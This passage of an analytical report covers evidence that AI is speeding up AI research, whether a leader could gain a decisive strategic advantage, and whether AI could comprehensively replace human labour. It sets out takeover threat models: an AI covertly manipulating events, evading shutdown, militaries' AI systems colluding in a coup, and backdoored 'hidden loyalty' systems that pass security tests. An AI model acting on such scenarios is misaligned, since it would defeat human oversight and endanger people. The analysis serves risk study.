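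The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors'. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

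METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, this means that without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice that pace.

Anthropic's staff rate the help they get from AI far more highly. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. A twelvefold gain also does not show that Anthropic has crossed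 the threshold in the calibration, because the model is more capable than Opus 4.8 and the gain is therefore spread over more than 16 points.

Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. METR saw no shortage of data, computing power or algorithmic ideas that would halt progress within a year. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

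Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

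That is a serious reason for secrecy, but Anthropic's earlier public statements show why independent access matters. In August the company said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below a doubling, and it called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

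Even a doubling in the pace of progress would not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining if growing outside inputs helped produce it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the recent speed-up. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR's finding about training compute does not refute their argument, because AI companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

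### Performance on real research

AI systems do best when a computer can score the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but seldom succeed at complex debugging. Researchers have to do both kinds of work and decide which problems are worth solving.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of credit for using AI models. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both.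 A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may judge new attempts at it harshly. But the authors were well qualified to see what was missing. The study also shows that human researchers can still be needed when AI writes a high share of the code, since the agents wrote all the code and still failed to produce acceptable research.

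Time horizons give a more favourable picture. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, has a time horizon of about 4 hours at an 80% success rate and at least 16 hours at 50%. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring longer time horizons. The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that such numbers apply to real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their AI systems succeed at internal tasks of different lengths. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these data that the systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI allows for vague or impossible instructions and faulty tools.

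Naam calculates that time horizons estimated from index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Experts in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers on whom METR bases its task lengths, which would explain part of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied.

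Naam's earlier article, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), used the model from Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, 9% and 15%, imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Naam also wrote that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's later findings are some evidence against that view, but he replies that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. METR's lower estimate for all developers' models is consistent with this. Naam concedes that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

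His evidence is strong on how well AI works unaided, but weaker on how much it helps people. A researcher who can check an answer in a few minutes may save hours by using a system that fails half the time. The same system would be a poor choice to run a laboratory alone, because its errors would accumulate with nobody to catch them.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about where the automation of AI research was heading. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine came from universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

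That proportion does not represent the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept, although the interviewers looked for critics and asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them.

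Seventeen interview participants described a similar path: AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research, and finally runs complete research cycles. They disagreed about what would follow, with university researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which may make them better informed, but they also work in organisations that are betting heavily on automation. We can't tell from the interviews which of these explains the difference.

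Forecasts of full automation differ just as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

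METR's report led several forecasters to expect automation sooner. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which is lower than the estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Some recent forecasts have underestimated speed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

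Todd's extrapolation assumes the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work Claude has taken over. If companies automate the easiest tasks first, progress on the index could slow well before it reaches 100%. The forecast is a reasonable warning that automation could come quickly, but six months of ratings by Anthropic's own models cannot establish a date for it.

### Why the remaining distance is hard to measure

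Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described systems that could complete 40-hour research projects on their own. Starting from METR's 4 hours, reaching that length at 80% reliability would take a little over three doublings of the time horizon, or about 13 months at one doubling every four months. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes, it would take about seven doublings, or almost two and a half years at the same pace. A 40-hour project is also much shorter than the process of designing and training a successor.

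The two starting points differ mainly because test tasks come with clear instructions and automatic grading, while everyday research often has neither. On Anthropic's index, Claude leads about a quarter of research so far. The index could reach 100% while humans still supervise the work, and their time could then limit the pace of research.

METR's estimate is of a different quantity, the speed of progress when people and AI work together. That speed can double while AI working alone remains unreliable, because people choose the tasks and discard the failures. It can also rise because a company spends more. A measured speed-up therefore cannot be converted into a percentage of the way to full automation.

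Cunningham and colleagues want companies to measure the feedback loop itself by running randomised trials of how much researchers gain from more capable models. They also want data on how AI performs on real model-training problems and on what AI companies spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents. Companies could publish some of those figures without revealing the research methods that Anthropic wants to protect.

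## What a decisive strategic advantage is and what lead it would take

Suppose AI research does accelerate, and one developer reaches that point a few months before anyone else. Many people expect that developer, or the government behind it, to become unbeatable. That would depend on how long the lead lasts and what the developer or government could do with better AI in that time.

### What counts as decisive

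Bostrom's definition requires an advantage large enough for complete world domination, which is a very high standard. The holder has to be stronger than all its opponents combined, because they could unite against it, and it has to survive their response. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since domination may require safety from both existing and future attacks. An AI system could therefore cause human extinction without a decisive strategic advantage, for example if it killed everyone but broke down in the process.

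Commercial success falls well short of this standard. If most of the world's offices ran on one company's AI, the company would be extremely rich, but its customers would still decide what to use the AI for. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) notes that all the copies of an AI system could together outdo the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies.

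Being first with a technology doesn't guarantee a decisive strategic advantage either, because the benefit can disappear quickly. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of navies. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later.

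Military superiority comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage, but it can also fall short. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have removed that threat too and could do what it liked with its rivals, so only this second level meets Bostrom's definition.

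In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. This comparison is limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and few allies. A country with the same advantage over Russia or China could still lose its largest cities to nuclear retaliation within hours.

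Kokotajlo uses chess Elo ratings to describe such advantages. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany was about 400 points stronger than Poland in 1939, but that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined. That gap would give the Axis only a 15% chance of winning. A country can therefore be far stronger than each of its neighbours and still lose to all of them combined. Even a 400-point lead over the rest of the world combined would leave a 10% chance of defeat, which is a terrible risk to take against opponents with nuclear weapons.

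To meet the definition, the holder only has to be able to take over the world. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. Bostrom uses a separate word, "singleton", for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could create one.

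### Who could hold it

The most familiar candidate for gaining a decisive strategic advantage is a state. The experts Amadori and colleagues group under the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country with superhuman AI to be able to neutralise its opponents' defences quickly and with few resources. They think it could then force every other country to stop its AI programmes, and could stay in charge indefinitely. Some of them hope for a less coercive outcome, in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead and uses its lead to negotiate limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

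A small group inside a state or company could also take control. Thousands of people may work on an AI system that only a few command. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which such a group could seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to no one else. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with hidden loyalties that would pass security tests, be adopted by the armed forces and then support a coup. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design.

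People plotting a coup could use AI in place of soldiers and officials, so they would need to win over fewer people, and fewer could report them. Amadori and colleagues use the phrase "snap coup" for a sudden seizure of power by whoever controls a superintelligent system. They mention that one engineer could insert a backdoor, a hidden means of control. A country that won an AI race might therefore still have its government overthrown from within.

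An AI system acting against its operators could also hold a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion below Grace's summary, Kokotajlo suggests that the conflict might look like a world war between groups of humans, with the AI secretly manipulating events or advising one side, rather than the war between robots and humans that people tend to imagine. He compares it to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each begun by a few hundred men. Other participants object that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and many local allies. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system would find human allies too.

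### Three months ahead at ten times the speed

The argument that AI will produce a decisive strategic advantage depends on all four of these steps happening. First, one developer or country takes the lead in AI. Second, the lead grows, usually because AI has begun to automate AI research. Third, the leader turns its better AI into weapons, influence or some other usable form of power. Fourth, it uses that power before its rivals catch up.

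Suppose, for example, that the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival when AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast. Over the next three months, the leader makes as much progress as it previously would have in 30. The rival then reaches the point where the leader's acceleration began, and accelerates in the same way. From then on, the leader is ahead by 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace, but the rival can make that much progress in three months.

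A widening gap in capability doesn't necessarily mean a longer lead in time. According to the dominance doctrine, any gap in AI capabilities can only widen once AI does the research, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Ord also warns that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all. Kokotajlo's *Review* compares the situation to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead is still only three seconds ahead at full speed.

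Even a constant lead in time is an optimistic assumption for the leader. If part of the acceleration comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the rival benefits from those at once. Suppose that the rival starts three months behind and that both developers end up ten times as fast. They receive the public part of the speed-up on the same day, but the rival reproduces the leader's private part three months late. If p is the private share of the speed-up, the leader ends up ahead by 3 + 27p months' worth of progress at the old pace. At the new pace, that is a lead of 0.3 + 2.7p months.

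| Share of the speed-up that is private | Gap in progress, at the old pace | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 30 months | 3 months |
| Half | 16.5 months | about 50 days |
| A tenth | 5.7 months | about 17 days |
| None | 3 months | about 9 days |

The gap in progress grows in every row except the last, but the leader has less time to act than it had before the acceleration in all but the first. A lead in time would grow only if the leader had something its rival could not reproduce on the same schedule, such as many more chips or a way to obstruct the rival's work.

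### Can gradual progress be enough?

Bostrom thought that a sudden jump in AI capability would make a decisive strategic advantage more likely, because the leading project could complete the transition to superintelligence before any other had properly started. He also expected the gap between leading projects to matter. In the historical examples he considered, leaders were between a few months and a few years ahead. If the transition took only weeks, a lead of a few months could be enough.

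Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped create the training method behind ChatGPT, replied in a guest contribution to Grace's summary that new technologies usually spread. A small group with an invention tends to sell it, because it is worth more when more people use it. If the group keeps the invention to itself, the rest of the world still does more research in total and eventually overtakes the group. Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

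The budget in that calculation now looks small. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. By Christiano's reasoning, a project with 100 billion dollars would need only a 100-fold jump. It might not have to outproduce the whole world. One participant in the discussion argued that controlling the world's most important armed forces would be enough, and that a system good at stealing could skip much of the productive work. Christiano answered that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it rob them.

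In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of gradual progress but argued that someone could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano had suggested that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. He reasoned that if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would have the same effect. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI system would gain the ability to take over, even if progress was gradual.

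The historical comparison probably overstates the leader's advantage. The Germany of 1939 relied on fuel, spare parts and trading partners that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks and aircraft might soon have stood idle. Even if Kokotajlo's figure of 30 years is right, the leader in the example falls far short, because its three-month lead is worth only two and a half years at the old pace. If progress were 100 times the old pace, the same lead would be worth 25 years, close to his 30.

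In his *Review*, Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time, and had overlooked that a lead in time shrinks when most progress is public. He now thinks that if the leader contributes only a small share of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He concluded that gradual progress works strongly against a decisive strategic advantage to the extent that many different projects contribute to that progress.

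The correction leaves a narrower disagreement. Kokotajlo still thinks a single company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead and easily win a war, and could do so in less and less time as progress speeds up, but he doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't need to fight the US government if it could take over that government through lobbying, activism and some trickery.

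### How long can a leader stay ahead?

Recent leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap between the best models and open models, which anyone can download and run, at about four months. A country with enough chips but no research programme of its own could therefore download a model as capable as today's best by early next year.

A lag of this kind is only a rough guide to a race for world domination. It compares released models, so a developer that kept its best system for internal use would be further ahead than the comparison suggests. Kokotajlo expects leading companies to "go quiet" in this way once the stakes are high enough. Investors or governments could fund them while they kept their discoveries secret. Open models would also stop closing the gap if the companies that release them kept the next ones secret.

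A leader would also have to prevent theft. Kokotajlo argues that people would leak and spy at roughly the same rate as today even if research became much faster, so the leader would make many more discoveries before its secrets got out. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. England, by contrast, failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, because entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out the plans.

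Spying could erase an AI company's lead faster than it erased the American lead in nuclear weapons. Even with stolen information, Soviet engineers had to obtain uranium and build the plants to process it. A thief who copies a trained AI model needs only suitable chips to run it, so a three-month lead could disappear in a day. The company could regain its lead by continuing to improve its own version, but a thief with comparable hardware would have equally capable AI systems to do research.

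Lagging rivals could also share their research. Kokotajlo thinks such coalitions would be difficult, because AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project, which might gain the advantage itself. That is true, but the outcome would be very different if several governments controlled the AI rather than one.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

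Nuclear weapons make it hard to turn a lead in AI into world domination. Countries that have them try to preserve a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after an enemy attacks first. They hide missiles in submarines and move others around on trucks. To dominate such a country, whoever led in AI would have to destroy, disable or intercept nearly all of these weapons, or persuade the people in charge not to use them.

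Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might reveal the position of submarines, making the ocean "transparent", and locate every mobile launcher on land. It might also allow a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived the first attack. Amadori and colleagues, drawing on Aschenbrenner and on *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* by the US research institute RAND, add that cyberattacks might completely disable a country's ability to retaliate. These capabilities are all hypothetical.

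The attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten only 60% of the time. With a 99% chance, at least one submarine still survives about one time in ten. If a single surviving submarine launches 16 missiles with four warheads each, a defence that stops 95% of the warheads will let about three through.

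In practice, the chances would not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine at once, and an error in the method might cause the attacker to miss them all. Complete success could therefore be more likely than calculated, but failure would also be more disastrous. The attacker would have to trust a system it had never been able to test in a real war.

Cyberattacks can be fast because software can spread around the world without a factory. But militaries have long planned for the loss of their communications. Britain has had at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at all times since 1969, and each submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack destroys the government. Cutting the link to London would not necessarily prevent a missile launch, and might even persuade the commander to open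 the letter.

Defenders can use AI too. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a "fog of war machine" that creates deceptions to hide an attacker's intentions. The same technology could produce false submarine noises or decoy launchers, making the forces needed for a second strike harder to find. A government that feared a disarming attack could also send more submarines to sea. It could give commanders more freedom to launch, but that would raise the risk of accidental war. Chan and colleagues note that AI could make the world more stable if it improved capabilities in areas where defence has the advantage.

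### How much can a leader build in three months?

Even a brilliant weapon design still has to be built. Chan and colleagues point out that superhuman AI might not speed up technological development very much, because experiments take time and manufacturers need specialised materials. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb, although it consumed 0.4% of US economic output. A system to track submarines across whole oceans might require thousands of new sensors, ships or satellites, and a missile defence would need many interceptors.

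Aschenbrenner imagines the military progress of the 20th century taking place in less than a decade. At ten times the historical rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of normal progress. That is usually a modest edge. For example, an army from 1912 would have had no overwhelming advantage over one from 1910. Occasionally it matters far more, as when the atomic bomb went from a research programme to a weapon in the two and a half years before August 1945.

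The leader's existing strength also matters. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a nation's power will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. A country with slightly better AI but a tenth of its rival's chips might be weaker overall. Shipyards, drone factories and trained crews matter too. A leader with large arms industries could immediately use better AI to plan operations or control drones it already owned, whereas a company with only data centres would first have to gain control of someone else's army.

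A severe cyberattack looks feasible for the leader in the example within three months, because hacking is largely digital and AI is already good at it. Disarming every nuclear power in that time doesn't look feasible unless most of the necessary sensors and interceptors already exist. A three-month lead could therefore give the leader subnuclear dominance for a while, but it is very unlikely to give it a decisive strategic advantage by military means.

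### Would the leader use it in time?

Rivals might attack the leader before it gained a decisive advantage. A country that believed another would soon be able to dominate it might see attacking early as less dangerous than doing nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect some leaders to consider sabotage or attacks on data centres for the same reason, and base a strategy of deterrence on that threat.

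A rival can act early only if it knows what is happening. In Grace's summary, Bostrom expects large projects to be easy to monitor, while small ones designed from the start to be secret could be hard to trace. Today's leading AI projects need enormous data centres, so foreign governments know roughly where they are, but it is harder for them to see what happens inside. A government might discover a tenfold acceleration only after most of the three months had passed, or attack because it wrongly believed that one had begun.

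The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. It is still unclear whether that four-year lead gave it a decisive strategic advantage, and participants in the discussion below Grace's summary disagree. One thought that destroying Soviet cities with the first few bombs and then quickly building more might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe in response.

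An AI leader would face the same uncertainty with much less time to resolve it. Most governments would refuse a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed. One participant suggests that an AI system without moral limits or aversion to risk might accept it because the potential gain is so large. Bostrom also thinks a superintelligent system would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive strategic advantage to create a singleton. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about people and imagines a human project that limits itself to helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

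### The capability each holder would need

A state already has an army, factories and legal authority over its people. To dominate the world by force, it would also need AI that could overcome every other country's nuclear deterrent, and it would have to use that AI before its rivals caught up or attacked. Overcoming those deterrents would require enormous advances in sensing, missile defence or cyberwarfare, and the equipment to exploit them.

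A small group trying to seize power in its own country could succeed with a smaller advantage, because it would not have to find foreign submarines. It would need AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part, or AI good enough at persuasion and hacking to bring existing forces under the group's control. Some of that work is routine, so the AI might not have to be superintelligent. But the armed forces and government would first have to rely on the AI.

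An AI system acting alone would need the same abilities as the group, and would also have to avoid being switched off by its operators, keep access to computing hardware and find people or machines to act for it. It might need less than a state would if several nuclear powers had already handed the running of their armed forces to AI, and those AI systems cooperated with one another. The systems could then take over from the inside without having to defeat anyone's second strike, because they would control the weapons themselves. In the discussion of his *Review*, Kokotajlo describes this as a coup in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and replace the old order.

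Seizing a single country therefore takes the least capability, and a small group inside its government or its leading AI company is in the best position to do it. That would be a disaster for the people who live there, but it would not give the group a decisive strategic advantage, because to dominate the rest of the world it would have to overcome the same nuclear arsenals as any other government.

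## What comprehensive human replacement is and what it would take

Comprehensive human replacement could come about because employers, ministries and consumers kept choosing AI over people whenever AI was cheaper or better. No country or AI system would have to overcome everyone else, as it would to dominate the world. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call dangers of this kind "systemic" because they arise from the way AI fits into society and do not require any AI system to misbehave.

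### Two tests

Human replacement is comprehensive only if AI can do nearly every job for less than a person would charge, and institutions can carry on without people's labour, taxes or consent. These jobs include physical work such as plumbing and nursing, and institutional work such as policing, judging and governing.

To meet the cost test, an AI system must be cheap enough as well as skilled enough. One that did a bookkeeper's job for $500 an hour would replace hardly any bookkeepers. The dependence test concerns what would happen if people refused to cooperate. If most of a country's soldiers, tax officials and power-station engineers stayed at home tomorrow, its government would soon have to negotiate with them, whereas a government that met the dependence test could ignore them.

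A country could meet one test without the other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points to "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so it partly meets the dependence test without any AI. AI might also do nearly all the work in a country whose citizens own the machines, can still switch them off and elect the government.

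Job losses in particular occupations, as when the loom replaced weavers, meet neither test. Even mass unemployment might be temporary. Grey and Segerie treat it as a possible catastrophe from which society could recover, but they count permanent disempowerment as an existential risk.

The "replacement doctrine" of Amadori and colleagues also differs from comprehensive human replacement, despite its name. Some of its adherents expect AI to leave almost everyone unemployed, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both written that demand for human labour will disappear. But the doctrine's adherents assume that sovereign states will survive and that people will remain owners and consumers, so they can expect AI to meet the cost test but never the dependence test.

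### Why having a job does not guarantee a good wage

Economists have a standard argument that people would still find work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft ten contracts or answer 20 letters, while a person can draft one contract or answer ten letters. The AI is ten times as good at contracts but only twice as good at letters. If computing time is limited, it makes sense to use it for contracts and let the person answer letters. The person has a "comparative advantage" in letters, despite being worse at them than the AI.

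Comparative advantage determines which job the person does, but it does not set the wage. The AI can answer a letter for 10 cents, so nobody has a reason to pay a person more than that. At ten letters an hour, the person earns $1 an hour, and would earn only 20 cents an hour drafting contracts. A person who answered letters as fast as the AI would earn $2 an hour. If computing that costs $2 an hour does the same work as a person, the wage cannot stay above about $2 an hour, however long the person trained for the job. A legal minimum wage above that rate wouldn't oblige employers to hire anyone.

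The ceiling on wages rises and falls with the price of computing. If chip factories could not keep up with demand and drug companies were willing to pay $60 an hour for computing, a person who could match an hour of the AI's work could earn up to $60. Optimism about wages therefore depends on computing staying scarce. Cheaper chips and more efficient software would lower the ceiling again.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities harder to afford even as the economy as a whole grew. Low wages would be more alarming in that case than if everything became cheap. Someone earning two dollars an hour might be unable to afford housing, even if AI had made legal advice and private tuition almost free.

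### When wages rise before they fall

The ceiling applies to a job only once AI can do it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies what happens to wages during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform every task people can. The paper treats work as a collection of tasks that machines learn to do in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital, such as machines and computers. Automation tends to lower pay by pushing workers into the tasks that remain, while more capital tends to raise it by making the whole economy more productive.

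A much simpler, invented economy shows both forces at work. It has nine machines for every worker. A machine does as much as a person at any task it can do at all, and buyers spend the same amount on every task. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. As long as a machine costs less to hire than a person, the wage is

w = (K/L × (1 − a)/a)^a

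measured so that the wage is 1 when machines can do nothing.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Workers' share of output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 70% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| 70% | 8.6 | 30% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| All | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Until machines can do about half the tasks, output grows faster than the workers' share of it shrinks, so wages triple. After that, wages fall because too many workers compete for the remaining tasks. By the time machines can do 90% of the tasks, wages are back where they started, although the economy produces ten times as much. Kulveit and colleagues include a graph, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages also rise and then collapse before machines can do everything.

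More capital can delay the fall in wages. If the invented economy had 900 machines per worker by the time machines could do 90% of the tasks, the wage would be 63 instead of 1. But once machines could do the remaining 10%, the wage would drop to 1 regardless of the number of machines, because a worker would then be worth exactly as much as one more machine.

Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if there are enough tasks too complex for machines. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They add that a shortage of something nobody can manufacture, such as land, could make the fall worse. Automating research could instead raise productivity so much that workers and owners both gain.

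*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing can do all economically valuable work and the supply of computing keeps growing. It separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for continued growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. Computing eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the value of the computing needed to replace each worker, and labour's share of total income approaches zero.

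The title refers to what would happen if people then stopped working. In the invented economy with 900 machines per worker and full automation, output would fall by about 0.1%. People in Restrepo's model could still earn high wages if computing were valuable enough. But a general strike would achieve nothing, so his result is as relevant to the dependence test as to the cost test.

Neither model predicts when AI will be able to do everything, or shows that it ever will. They show what follows if it does.

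### What might keep people employed

The simplest reason to expect people to keep their jobs is that some tasks may never be automated. Even a few such tasks can be worth a great deal when everything around them is cheap, as the wage of 63 illustrates. In past automation, each machine did one narrow thing and people did the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs because it could also do the rest. A person using a calculator still had to know which sum to do, but AI systems increasingly handle both that and the arithmetic. The human brain is also finite, so there is probably a limit to the complexity of the tasks it can perform, though machines might take a very long time to reach that limit.

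Humans may keep physical jobs longer than office jobs. Software can be copied in seconds, but somebody has to build every robot, and a robot plumber would have to work in cramped, wet, unfamiliar places. The wage ceiling for a plumber depends on the price of a robot that can do the same job. If one cost $50,000 and worked for 20,000 hours, it would cost $2.50 an hour plus electricity and repairs. The ceiling would then be nearly as low as in the letters example, but no such robot is on sale.

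People also pay for some services because a person provides them. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet audiences still watch human champions. People may also want priests, athletes and some nurses and teachers to be human. Cheaper AI services can't replace this work when customers want a person to do it, so wages for it could stay high as long as other people had money to spend on it.

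New kinds of work could also appear. According to Amadori and colleagues, the investor Marc Andreessen expects automation to make existing goods so cheap that demand for new ones surges and creates jobs. He has also speculated that venture capital, his own profession, might be the only occupation left once AI does everything else. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study published with the freelancing platform Upwork in November 2026, offers some early support for the idea of new work, reporting that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. However, both companies profit from that message, and the finding comes from a period in which AI still needs a lot of human help. If AI met the cost test, it could do most of the new jobs too.

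Work that people do for the sake of human contact is the most durable of these possibilities, and it might prevent AI from ever fully meeting the cost test. It would do less to keep institutions dependent on people, because a government doesn't need workers such as chess champions to collect revenue or put down a rebellion.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

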